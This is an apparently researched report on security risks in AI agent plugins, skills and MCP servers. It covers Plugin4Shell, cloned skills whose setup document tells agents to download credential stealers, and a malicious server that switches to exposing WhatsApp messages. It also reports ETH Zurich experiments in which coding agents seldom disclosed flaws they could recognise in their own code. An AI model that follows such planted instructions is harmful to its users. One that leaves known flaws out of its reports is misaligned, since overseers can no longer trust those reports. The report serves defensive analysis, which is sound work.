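Pinning is meant to protect users from harmful updates. A plugin marketplace records a commit hash, a 40-character code that identifies one exact version of the plugin's files. The user's agent should then install only that version, even if the developer later changes the repository.

AIR found in May 2026 that four widely used coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell and published it on 17 September.

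The fix is to have the agent compare the plugin files it fetched with the pin and stop if they do not match. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a one-line change.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to do anything. However, the attacker must control a plugin's repository, for example through a stolen maintainer account or because the plugin's author turns dishonest, and the user must have that plugin. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, adds that the attack avoids a click only when automatic updates are on.

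GitHub disputes that Copilot is affected. A spokesperson told The Register that GitHub's hosting site already blocks a step the attack needs, according to Pixel Magazine's *Falha 0-click em agentes de código IA expõe plugins a ataque total* (2026). AIR replied that Copilot also accepts marketplaces hosted elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket, where that protection is missing.

Both statements can be true, and together they make the flaw narrower than AIR's headline about "millions of agents" suggests. AIR accepts that restricting a marketplace to GitHub would weaken the attack on every agent except Gemini CLI, where the flaw works differently. For the other three agents, the main danger therefore came from plugins hosted outside GitHub. The "millions" appears to describe how many people use the agents, not how many had such a plugin.

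GitHub's answer is still an incomplete defence of Copilot. GitHub promises in its documentation that a pinned plugin stays the same when the repository changes, but Copilot cannot guarantee this for repositories on other sites unless it checks what it installed.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) is the most detailed public check of the repairs. It compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September.

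| Agent | Vendor's response | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix to AIR on 17 June | Version 2.1.179, released 16 June |
| Codex | OpenAI added a check of pinned plugins | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub says the flaw does not affect it | None found |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch a product it is retiring | None planned |

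As of early December 2026, there seem to be no later reports of a Copilot fix. Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer Antigravity tools, which reportedly do not have the flaw. Pixel Magazine points out that old installations of Gemini CLI, forgotten on a laptop or in an automated system, remain vulnerable.

Anthropic fixed its agent fastest but told users the least. None of the nine change notes that Digital Matters found for version 2.1.179 mentions the pin check, whereas OpenAI's change list does. A company that uses such notes to decide which updates are urgent had no reason to install Anthropic's quickly. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. Keeping quiet until the other vendors had fixed their agents would have been sensible in June, but it is harder to defend after AIR published the flaw.

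### Which remedies would have worked

No single remedy covers all three cases. The table gives the likely effect of each one, and nobody has tested these combinations directly.

| Remedy | postmark-mcp | AIR's skill | Plugin4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat scans of the published version | Possibly | No | No |
| Verified pinning | Yes, until the user updates | No | Yes |
| Releases signed by the developer | No | No | Only if the attacker lacks the signing key |
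| Limits on what a tool may do | Only with a rule on recipients | Probably | Less damage, but the swap still works |

A marketplace that scanned every new version of postmark-mcp would have examined the harmful one, but it might have missed the added recipient, because the change was small and an email server is supposed to send emails. A reviewer who compared each version with the previous one would have had a better chance of noticing it, since a new recipient stands out more in a short list of changes than in a whole program.

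Repeat scans would not have caught AIR's skill because its files never changed. A scanner would also have to regularly reread the linked pages, and a page could still change between scans. With Plugin4Shell, a marketplace could scan the pinned version every day and find the same clean code while users' agents installed something else. A scan on the user's computer would be more useful in that case.

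Deleting a harmful tool that was found late may not undo all the damage. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* warns that instructions a malicious skill has written into an agent's memory file can remain after the user deletes the skill. Someone also has to inspect that file.

Verified pinning directly fixes Plugin4Shell, and it would have kept existing users of postmark-mcp on a harmless version. It would not have helped a new user who pinned the harmful release without examining it. Pinning also blocks security fixes along with harmful changes. For instance, a team that pinned an old version of the LiteLLM gateway would have kept the flaw that attackers later used. Pinning therefore works best when someone regularly reviews new versions and updates the pin, which few volunteers or small companies have time to do.

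A developer's signature proves who released a file and that nobody altered it afterwards. But the developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the harmful version as easily as the others, and AIR could have signed its skill. For Plugin4Shell, a developer's signature would stop an attacker who had taken over the repository without getting the developer's key, but not a developer who had turned dishonest. If the marketplace signed the exact files it had reviewed, its signature would stop both, but only if the agent checked it against the files it was about to install, a step the four agents skipped for pins.

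Limits on what a tool may do might have been the best protection against AIR's skill, because they don't depend on recognising harmful code in advance. Requiring approval before the agent ran a downloaded program, or letting it connect only to approved addresses, would have given the user or the company a chance to stop the skill. These limits have to apply to the agent, because a skill acts through the agent's existing access. They also have to be specific. A sandbox that kept postmark-mcp away from the user's files would still have let it send copies of every email, since its function was to send email. Blocking the copies would have required a rule about who may receive them, or a separate record of recipients that the server could not change.

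## How flaws travel when skills and code are copied

Pinning, signatures and marketplace scans depend on knowing where a tool came from, but a copied skill seldom includes that information. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* that skills usually have no version history, no list of dependencies and no field for their source. An author can copy a skill, rename it, translate the instructions, replace a block of code and publish the result as new.

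Ordinary packages are easier to trace than copied skills, because programs list the packages they depend on, and a package manager can deliver a fix. A correction to a skill does not reach its copies, as with Anthropic's SQLite server and the starter template.

### A package that did not exist

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026) traced how one mistake spread through copying. On 17 October 2025, a developer added 47 skills written by a language model to a public repository, apparently without reviewing them. At least two included instructions for agents to run an npm package called react-codeshift, which did not exist. The model had probably combined the names of two real packages.

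By January 2026 the name appeared in 237 repositories. About a hundred were forks that kept the file in its original place. One user had copied it into more than 30 repositories of their own, and someone had translated it into Japanese.

Anyone could have registered the unused name and published malware under it. Eriksen, who works in software security, registered it first, with an empty package. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because automated mirrors and scanners fetch every new package. Downloads of an unused package then usually fall to zero, but this one kept getting between one and four a day. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the skills. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the published figures cover only six days.

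Nobody was harmed, and none of the repositories was widely used. The mistake was also unusually easy to neutralise because every copy referred to the same missing package, so registering that one name protected them all. A faulty line of code inside the skill would have needed a separate fix in each repository.

### How SkillReuse recognises a copy

Zhu and colleagues built SkillReuse, a program that compares skills in pairs. It splits each SKILL.md file into its metadata, its prose and its code, because someone who copies a skill may change only one of these parts.

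For each pair of skills, SkillReuse calculates eight numbers. Four measure the similarity of the whole text, the metadata, the prose and the code. Three more each multiply two of the metadata, prose and code scores, so that agreement in two parts can count for more than it would in the separate scores alone. The last compares the general shape of the files, such as their length and number of code blocks. SkillReuse adds up the eight numbers, using weights learned from labelled examples, and converts the total into a probability that one skill is a copy or variant of the other.

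In one case, a developer wrote a skill for finding access flaws in websites, with 26 blocks of code in its main file. Another developer moved all the code into separate files. The code similarity between the two versions was therefore zero, but their metadata similarity was about 0.95 out of 1, and the second version's metadata still named the original author.

The team tested SkillReuse on 300 labelled pairs, of which 150 were copies and 150 were unrelated. Of the copies, 75 came from GitHub's fork records, and the team made the other 75 by altering real skills. SkillReuse found 139 copies and wrongly flagged seven unrelated pairs. The 11 copies it missed were all heavily rewritten. On an enlarged, harder set of 450 pairs, its F1 score, which combines missed copies and false alarms into one measure where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.939 to 0.886.

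### Two thirds of 137,470 skills

Zhu and colleagues then ran SkillReuse on 137,470 skills from skillsmp.com, with a stricter threshold. It found 1.06 million matching pairs, and 66.8% of the skills belonged to at least one. Only 14.6% of the skills were exact duplicates, so a marketplace that removes identical files would miss most of the matches. The two skills had different authors in 95.3% of pairs, so an author who fixes one can rarely fix the other.

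The 66.8% figure is less certain than the benchmark results suggest. Half of the benchmark pairs were copies, but copies are very rare among the roughly five billion marketplace pairs that SkillReuse scored. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 unrelated pairs, errors would account for about 500,000 of the 1.06 million matches. A benchmark with 150 unrelated pairs cannot measure an error rate that small, and the researchers acknowledge that accuracy may differ outside the benchmark.

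Similar text also doesn't prove copying. Two authors may write similar skills independently, perhaps more often now that both can ask a language model to draft one.

The estimate of how many different skills exist is weaker still. SkillReuse reduces the 137,470 skills to 56,043 distinct ones, an average of 2.45 listings each, and calls the estimate conservative. But it groups skills whenever a chain of similar pairs connects them, even if the skills at the two ends have little in common. One group contains 61,651 skills, 45% of the total, which the estimate counts as a single skill. Outside that group, the average is about 1.35 listings per distinct skill.

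### Risky code in 938 skills

The researchers also tried using the matches to trace security problems. They searched all the skills for text patterns associated with common weaknesses and found 938 starting skills. These had 16,587 links to 6,376 related skills by 2,301 authors. In 2,676 of the links, or 16%, the related skill contained the same kind of pattern. (The paper's introduction describes the 2,676 as skills, but its results count links, and one skill can have several.)

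| Pattern | Starting skills | Links | Links that kept the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test attacks on web pages (cross-site scripting) | 613 | 10,224 | 15% |
| SQL injection text | 232 | 5,723 | 22% |
| Embedded secrets | 72 | 687 | 12% |
| Running user input as program code | 64 | 1,379 | 8% |
| Commands that open remote control of a computer | 37 | 338 | 48% |
| Unsafe handling of system commands | 24 | 210 | 10% |

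These patterns are often intentional. A skill that teaches an agent to test a website for SQL injection has to contain examples of SQL injection, and the two largest groups consist of this kind of attack text. One of the starting skills explains how to gain higher privileges on Linux. It has 22 matches, eight of which also contain remote-control commands, but that only shows the subject is popular.

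Embedded secrets, unsafe command handling and running user input as code are more likely to be mistakes. Together they survived in only about 9% of their links. This is weak evidence that copying removes flaws, because some of the linked skills may not be copies, and a text search can miss a flaw that someone has rewritten. The links also don't show which skill came first.

The team found 22 skills that installed the password-stealing program from the ClawHavoc campaign. Many other skills closely resembled them, but only three of these matches were with another skill that contained the malware. The attackers had probably added the malware to copies of legitimate skills. A marketplace that removed everything similar to a malicious skill would therefore delete many harmless skills, possibly including the one the attackers copied.

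### Cloned skills that turned malicious

Attackers can also copy a good skill for its reputation and change it later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published in August 2026, describes a campaign against users of two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. On 2 July, an attacker copied Paperclip's whole public repository into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. By 5 July the copied skills, still unchanged, were on skills.sh, the marketplace run by the hosting company Vercel.

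On 11 July the attacker added instructions that led agents to download a program that stole passwords and access keys. The instructions were in a setup document, which the main skill files instructed agents to open when they needed to install or start Paperclip. Someone who read only the main files would have seen ordinary tasks.

The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI that month. Other researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills remained available for three weeks and appeared on the marketplace's trending list. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. Copies of the instructions may remain in other repositories and on users' computers, and nobody has reported how many.

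### What the 1.7 million installs count

According to Zenity Labs, the Paperclip skills had more than 1.7 million installs by 2 August. Zenity got this total by adding together the counters of several skills, and it stresses that it does not know how many people were affected. TechRadar reported the installs as downloads in *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

skills.sh's *Privacy* page explains how the counters work. The installation program reports each skill it installs, and the site filters out repeats only within the same hour. A person who installs six skills from one repository therefore adds six to the total. An automated system that reinstalls them every day adds six more each time.

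Much of the 1.7 million total probably comes from counting one installation of the set six times, once for each skill. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and the six skills together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many, which suggests that most people or systems installed the whole set. If that pattern continued, 1.7 million installs represent about 280,000 installations of the set, by an unknown but smaller number of users. However, the counters miss anyone who turns reporting off.

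The total also includes installs from before 11 July, while the skills were still harmless. Even after that date, installing a skill was not enough for the theft to occur, as with ClawHavoc. The attacker may also have inflated the numbers, though nobody has shown that this happened. One skill already showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the attacker created the repository. An hourly filter would not stop someone who spread fake installs over time or across many network addresses.

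Zenity observed the theft when it ran the skills in a test environment. The company sells security for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes. Its report is more credible than many of the headlines based on it because Zenity itself warned about the install count.

### Coding agents that imitate insecure code

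A flaw can also spread without anyone copying a file, because an AI coding agent reads a project's existing code and may imitate it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested this at ETH Zurich by giving agents identical tasks and changing only the security of the surrounding code.

In the first experiment, agents had to write the server side of a web application. The 96 tasks combined 24 applications with four programming frameworks. Depending on the test, the project folder also contained secure finished applications, insecure ones or none. There were at most five, and the agent did not need them for its task. A solution succeeded only if it worked and resisted a set of prepared attacks.

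The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. In these languages, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. The researchers removed code where such a mistake had once occurred and asked the agent to write a replacement. In one task of each pair, similar code elsewhere in the project was safer than in the other. A solution succeeded if the project built and did not crash on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

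| Tasks | Models | Comparison | Average change in successful solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 web tasks | GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Insecure neighbours against none | Down 3.4 percentage points |
| 96 web tasks | The same three | Secure neighbours against none | Up 4.4 points |
| 20 C/C++ pairs | The same three, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Insecure code against secure code | Down 35.4 points |

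The 3.4-point web figure compares having insecure neighbouring applications with having none, while the 35.4-point C/C++ figure compares insecure surrounding code with secure surrounding code. Comparing insecure with secure neighbours gives a web figure of 7.8 points, which is still much smaller than the C/C++ figure. One likely reason is that agents had to study the surrounding code to complete the C/C++ tasks, but could ignore the neighbouring web applications.

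GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42% in the C/C++ tasks. This is strong evidence of imitation, because the task and the test stayed the same. The drop does not predict how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary work, since the researchers chose places with a known flaw and similar code nearby.

Security prompts helped only partly. With no extra instruction, success rates in secure and insecure C/C++ projects differed by 25 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or asking for secure code, narrowed it to between 11 and 32. When asked for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time in the secure projects but 68% of the time in the insecure ones.

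In the web tasks, agents warned about copying bugs also benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style. The warned agents seem to have relied less on all the existing code, good or bad.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review their own flawed C/C++ solutions, the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Yet the five models seldom mentioned the flaw when they handed over their work. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of its flawed solutions, and three others never did. A separate review step might therefore catch many copied flaws, but the researchers did not test that as a remedy. They also requested reviews only of flawed code, so the results do not show how often a reviewing agent would wrongly flag good code.

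None of the experiment's tasks involved building MCP servers, skills or agent programs. A developer who asks an agent to add a tool to an insecure MCP server creates a similar situation, and the agent may well repeat the flaw.

### Keys and settings in published configuration files

An MCP configuration file lists the servers an AI application uses and often contains the keys those servers need. Developers sometimes publish these files along with the rest of a project. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. The company, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) still worked when it found them.

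In GitGuardian's chart of working secrets, 14% were login details for Postgres databases, which would be about 300 databases. According to a caption on the same page, the 14% is a share of all the leaked secrets, working or not. Google keys were the most common type, at 19.2%.

MCP files account for a small part of the 28.65 million new secrets GitGuardian found on public GitHub that year. The company doesn't say how many MCP configuration files it searched, so the results don't show what share of them leak secrets.

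GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides. Some show users how to put a key directly into the configuration file, and examples for Postgres servers include a full database address with a username and password. Someone who follows such a guide and then publishes the project also publishes the credentials. This explanation is reasonable, but GitGuardian did not trace the leaked files to the guides. A better test would compare leaks for servers whose guides put the key in the file with leaks for those whose guides keep it elsewhere.

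Published files can also spread risky settings. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public agent setups. Of the 1,063 that included MCP configuration, 260 (24.5%) had at least one MCP package without a fixed version. Two people who copy such a file may install different code, and someone who copies it later could get a harmful release, as with postmark-mcp.

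Broad permissions were less common. Of all 2,660 setups, 67 (2.5%) let the agent run a wide range of commands without asking, such as any Python program. In 101 setups (3.8%), a skill approved broad use of tools in advance. These settings may be intentional, and a sandbox or a stricter rule elsewhere may limit their effect.

The study relied on two programs written by the same team, and both initially misread one permission in Claude Code as dangerous. Kapner and colleagues caught the error by checking Anthropic's documentation and removed 62 findings. They did not run the setups or investigate where the settings came from, so the percentages describe the published files, not the effects of copying them.

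### Which links to harm researchers have measured

An inherited flaw causes harm only if someone copies it, the flaw remains in the copy, an agent runs the copy and an attacker exploits the flaw. None of these studies followed a flaw through all four steps to a victim. The clearest evidence of harmful behaviour comes from Zenity's cloned skills, but the attacker added that malware after copying clean files.

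| Link | What researchers measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Copied skills spread a mistake | Eriksen traced a false package name to 237 repositories | That agents caused the later downloads |
| Similar skills share risky code | Zhu and colleagues found it in 2,676 links | That one skill passed it to another, or that it is a flaw |
| Cloned skills steal credentials | Zenity Labs observed the theft in its own tests | How many users lost credentials |
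| Agents imitate insecure code | Sun and colleagues showed the effect in controlled experiments | That it also happens when agents build MCP servers or skills |
| Setup guides lead to leaked keys | GitGuardian counted the keys and checked which worked | That the guides caused the leaks |
| Copied settings expose users | Kapner and colleagues counted risky settings in public files | That copying spread the settings, or that they led to an attack |

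## How far the laboratories' security rules are followed

Official advice on many of these problems already existed. Anthropic's documentation, for example, had warned about skills that fetch outside pages before AIR showed what such a skill could do. The advice can make community tools safer only if developers follow it, and four studies from 2026 provide some evidence of how many do.

### What the documents ask for

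Technical standards often use "MUST", in capitals, for a requirement and "SHOULD" for a recommendation that a developer can set aside for a good reason. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, uses "SHOULD" for human approval. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show which tools the model can use, indicate when one runs and ask for confirmation. The November 2025 version of the specification made the same recommendations.

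Servers have firmer duties. They must check all inputs, control access, limit how often their tools run and sanitize what the tools return. Applications must also trust the labels that describe a tool's behaviour, called annotations, only if they come from a trusted server. But the protocol includes no test for any of this, so a server that skips all of these steps can still exchange valid messages with an application.

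The key principles in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification use stronger language on consent, stating that users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". However, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, quotes the specification as stating that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

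Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs. The NSA advises organisations to block each server from files and networks it does not use, and to isolate tools with the operating system's security features. It cites the GitHub MCP server as an example of too much access. Users gave the server access to all their repositories at once, so a malicious or compromised tool could copy private material into a public one.

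| Practice | Where it appears | Strength | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of tool calls | MCP specification | Recommended | The application, if its developer adds an approval step |
| Checks on inputs and access | MCP specification | Required of servers | Each server's own code |
| Least privilege | MCP project and NSA guidance | Recommended | A sandbox or similar limit, if someone sets one up |
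| Accurate tool descriptions | MCP specification | Assumed | Nothing in the protocol |
| A list of the tools a skill uses | Agent Skills specification | Optional | Nothing; the list approves tools in advance |

### Approval before a tool runs

Little more than a third of the open-source MCP applications that Majeed and colleagues studied ask for approval before running a tool. More of them let users switch servers or tools on and off in advance (77.2%) or keep a log (90.8%). An on/off list limits which tools the model can use but doesn't require approval for each use, and a log helps only after a tool has run.

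| Controls in the application | Share |
|---|---|
| Log, on/off list and approval | 32.3% |
| Log and on/off list, no approval | 40.0% |
| Log only | 16.4% |
| None of the three | 3.5% |
| Other combinations | About 8% |

A fifth of the applications have neither an on/off list nor an approval step. If a hostile web page causes the model to call a tool in one of these applications, the user has no chance to stop the call.

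Approval steps may be more common in assistants for end users than the overall rate of 37.2% suggests. These assistants make up 68.7% of the applications. The rest are developers' testing tools and components that manage servers, where asking the user to approve every call may make little sense. But even if every application with an approval step were an assistant, only about 54% of assistants would have one.

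The study used a language model to read up to 20 relevant files from each application and record whether the code contained an approval step. The model's labels were 96.5% accurate in a manual check of 30 applications. The study does not show how often people see an approval dialog, and users may turn the step off. In 5ire, a chat application, the user can allow a tool once, always or never, and choosing "always" stops the approval requests for that tool.

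Approval can also become outdated. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. According to the NSA, a server that users already trust can often gain new abilities without their renewed approval, as postmark-mcp did when it began copying emails.

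Missing approval steps matter more as tools become more powerful. Majeed and colleagues cite an analysis by Stein of 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that directly change something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% of tool use.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

The model that chooses a tool and the person who approves the call both usually rely on the tool's description. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 Python servers.

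The program DCIChecker collects the code behind each tool, including functions up to three calls away. It then asks a language model two opposite questions: whether the tool's description matches the code, and whether it conflicts with the code. If the answers differ, the program has the model compare both arguments and give a final answer. It uses both questions because the wording strongly affects the answer. In a test on real tools, asking only the first question found 47% of the mismatches. Asking only the second found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were false.

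DCIChecker found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.9%), on 775 servers (35.0%). Another 2,170 tools had no description to check, and leaving them out raises the share of tools with mismatches to 11.2%. One likely reason for the missing descriptions is that the official Python kit can take a tool's description from the programmer's notes in the code, so a developer who writes no notes may publish a tool without one.

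The true rate is probably a little higher. People checked 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and found eight false alarms and five missed mismatches. DCIChecker passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged, so the same miss rate across all the tools it passed would mean nearly 400 missed mismatches. That would bring the rate to about 13%, although five cases are too few for a firm estimate.

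About three quarters of the mismatches concern the tool's main function. The most common type, 35.4% of the total, is a description of something the code cannot do, which may only waste the user's time. The remaining quarter are undisclosed side effects, such as changing settings or sending data elsewhere. One tool is described as converting a "local PDF file" but uploads the file to an outside service.

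Another tool places orders on an exchange called MAX. According to its description, the user has to approve each order, but its code submits the order directly. The developer may have expected the AI application to ask for approval, since the specification makes that the application's job, but in most applications the user would not be asked.

The figures include outdated descriptions and vague ones such as "Process some data", so they do not measure dishonesty. Servers with at least three mismatched tools make up 8.3% of the collection but account for 60.3% of the mismatches, and tools on the same server often have the same kind of problem. Careless habits could easily produce this pattern. The servers come from *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, whose collection includes many abandoned projects, so users may encounter mismatches more or less often than these rates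 suggest.

### A permission list that restricts nothing

The header of a skill can include a field called "allowed-tools", which the Agent Skills specification defines as an optional, experimental list of tools approved in advance. In Claude Code, the listed tools run without a confirmation prompt during the turn that uses the skill. The agent can still call every other tool, even though the field's name suggests a limit.

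Pandey and colleagues compared these lists with what each skill's files appeared able to do. Of the 6,309 skills they studied, 6,061 had a header that software could read, and 770 of those (12.7%) listed at least one tool.

| Result | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| The list leaves out something the skill can do | 457 | 59% |
| The list includes something the skill does not need | 304 | 39% |
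| Both of these | 157 | 20% |
| The list matches | 166 | 22% |

The 59% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it depends on reading the list as a full statement of what a skill can do, which the specification does not require. Leaving a tool off the list also keeps its confirmation prompt, so an author who omits shell access may be acting carefully. A complete list could make the skill more dangerous by removing more prompts.

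The 304 skills that list tools they do not need, 5% of those with readable headers, are a more direct concern because they remove the prompts for those tools.

A phone app cannot use the camera without requesting access, so developers have an incentive to request too much. A skill's author has no such incentive, because the skill can use tools it does not list. Pandey and colleagues point to four proposals in the standard's repository for new fields to cover things the current one cannot express, such as credentials and environment variables. These fields would give reviewers more information, but they would limit a skill only if agents blocked everything it had not declared.

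Of the two marketplaces in the study, authors list tools more often on ClawHub than on skillsmp.com (17.7% against 9.9%), but their lists are less often complete, with 88% leaving something out, compared with 31% on skillsmp.com.

These results depend on a scanner that uses a language model to read each skill. Metano Labs, where three of the researchers work, built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. Test runs offer some support for the results. In those runs, 91 of the skills with lists used an ability that the researchers could compare with the list, and 54 of those used one they had not listed.

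### What OpenClaw users advise one another

Users can add some protections that a tool's developer left out. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines the security advice that OpenClaw users give on Reddit. The researchers, from York University in Canada, collected more than 25,000 posts published on 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026. Two language models selected 1,218 posts that were possibly about security, and people narrowed these to 162. The comments on those 162 posts contained 543 pieces of practical security advice.

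The team also examined 358 security-labelled issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository and kept 180 that described a concrete concern. Of these, 137 were closed, but a maintainer can close an issue without fixing anything, so this doesn't show how many were fixed.

| Advice from users | Share of the 543 | Closest official guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the agent can access | 27% | Least privilege (NSA) |
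| Run the agent in an isolated environment | 17% | Sandboxing (MCP project and NSA) |
| Monitor and record what it does | 14% | Logging of every tool call (NSA) |
| Be careful with skills and plugins | 12% | Maintained projects and code audits (NSA) |
| Protect passwords and keys | 10% | Partly covered by warnings about access tokens (NSA) |
| Require human approval | 10% | Confirmation of tool calls (MCP specification) |
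| Limit network exposure | 10% | Traffic filters and scans for open servers (NSA) |

The commenters' advice overlaps considerably with the NSA's. One commenter recommended giving the agent its own GitHub token that could only propose changes, which would avoid the broad access that the NSA criticises. Another told users to write their own skills and trust nothing in the store. This goes further than the NSA's advice to choose maintained projects and audit their code. Few people without programming experience could follow the second commenter's advice.

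The percentages measure how often people recommended a practice, not how often they follow it. Someone who recommends a container may not use one, and readers may ignore the advice. One comment can also contain several suggestions, and people who discuss security on Reddit are probably more interested in it than other users. The 10% for human approval and the 27% for limited access are therefore not estimates of how many OpenClaw users require approval or how many installations limit access.

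The 162 posts are also a poor measure of how often problems occur. People with a problem have more reason to post than people without one, and some never post. The filter may also have missed relevant posts. Akhond and colleagues found none in a random sample of 200 posts that both models had rejected, but about 24,000 posts were excluded, so the filter could still have missed more than 300. They therefore treat their counts as minimums and do not claim to measure how common each concern is.

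They argue that the repeated advice shows users compensating for weak built-in protection, and that agent programs should include these controls by default. This is convincing for sandboxing, which OpenClaw had offered since January but left off by default, so users had to learn from each other to turn it on. The argument is weaker for controls that OpenClaw has since made stricter, such as the login to its gateway.

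### Who has to do the work

The MCP specification makes server developers responsible for checking inputs, application developers for asking for approval, and users for giving consent. A danger can go unaddressed when each group expects another to deal with it, as may have happened with the tool for the MAX exchange. In its reply to OX on STDIO, Anthropic also left developers to check settings. The July 2026 revision leaves them even more of this work, as Kale and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* point out.

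Government guidance is mostly written for organisations with staff. In April 2026 the NSA (2026), Australia's cyber security agency and others published advice on the careful adoption of AI agents. The NSA's MCP guidance followed in May and recommends code audits, filters on outgoing traffic, an inventory of every MCP server and a connection to the organisation's security monitoring. Volunteers who maintain a server and people who install it on a laptop have none of these.

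Marketplaces can do more, because one review protects everyone who installs the reviewed version. Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces or independent assessors use a skill's files, rather than its author's list, to determine what it can do, and attach the result to that exact version. Nobody has tested whether this would help users choose.

The team also proposes manual review of skills with the riskiest combinations of capabilities. In its sample, 628 skills could read private data, take in untrusted content and send data out, which together are enough to leak information. The researchers consider that few enough to read, but it is 10% of the sample, and 10% of the 67,453 skills in the ClawHub scanner study would be more than 6,700. A marketplace would need to pay people to review that many skills and their later updates.

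### Legal duties of volunteer projects

The two best-known American state laws on advanced AI do not apply to ordinary tool builders, because publishing an MCP server or a skill does not involve training a model. California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models above a very high threshold of computing power, and most of its duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers large developers of such models.

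The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer, because it covers software in general. It applies to products supplied as part of a commercial activity, so it normally excludes a free hobby project that makes the developer no money. Accepting donations does not change this if the developer is not seeking a profit. A developer who charges for a tool, or publishes it to sell a related service, may count as a manufacturer and have to handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates.

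Foundations and similar organisations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties under the Act, such as maintaining a security policy, and do not face its fines. Companies that build a volunteer's code into their own products will have to check it and report any vulnerability they find to the maintainer. The Act's rules on reporting exploited vulnerabilities have applied since September 2026, but most of its other duties start in December 2027.

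This arrangement puts the legal burden on those who earn money from the software, which seems fair. But when a person installs a free skill directly from its author, no company in between has a duty to check it.

### Stricter defaults and unpaid maintainers

Stricter defaults, such as OpenClaw's gateway settings, protect people who never read security guidance. Defaults in shared code can also reach many projects. Majeed and colleagues found that 81.1% of MCP applications use an official development kit to communicate with servers. A kit could block tool calls until the developer either supplies an approval step or states that the application does not need one, though it cannot design the application's approval dialog.

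Maintainers have reasonable objections. A stricter default can break existing installations, and an unpaid developer then has to answer the complaints. A volunteer who wrote a tool for personal use and shared it for free has not promised to support strangers. Even the maintainers of Anthropic's archived SQLite server declined an outside improvement because they wanted less maintenance work.

Users may also want fewer restrictions. An agent that stops for approval before every action cannot finish a long task overnight, and a developer testing a server on an isolated machine may gain little from confirmation prompts. Pandey and colleagues cite evidence that people get used to security warnings, which makes repeated warnings a weak protection on their own.

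As a compromise, the MCP specification recommends asking the user to confirm sensitive operations. The application must then identify which operations are sensitive. It cannot rely on annotations from an unknown server, which the specification classes as untrusted, and roughly a tenth of tool descriptions do not match the code. The application therefore needs its own rules, such as asking the user before any unfamiliar tool changes files or sends data, and a sandbox to enforce them.

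The objection about user choice is a good reason to make a safe default adjustable, but not to leave it off. Users who understand the risk can change the setting, and the default protects everyone else. The objection about unpaid work is stronger, and is a reason to put safeguards in the development kits, large agent programs and marketplaces, many of which are backed by companies or foundations. Volunteers would still need to describe their tools accurately and update the description when the code changes.
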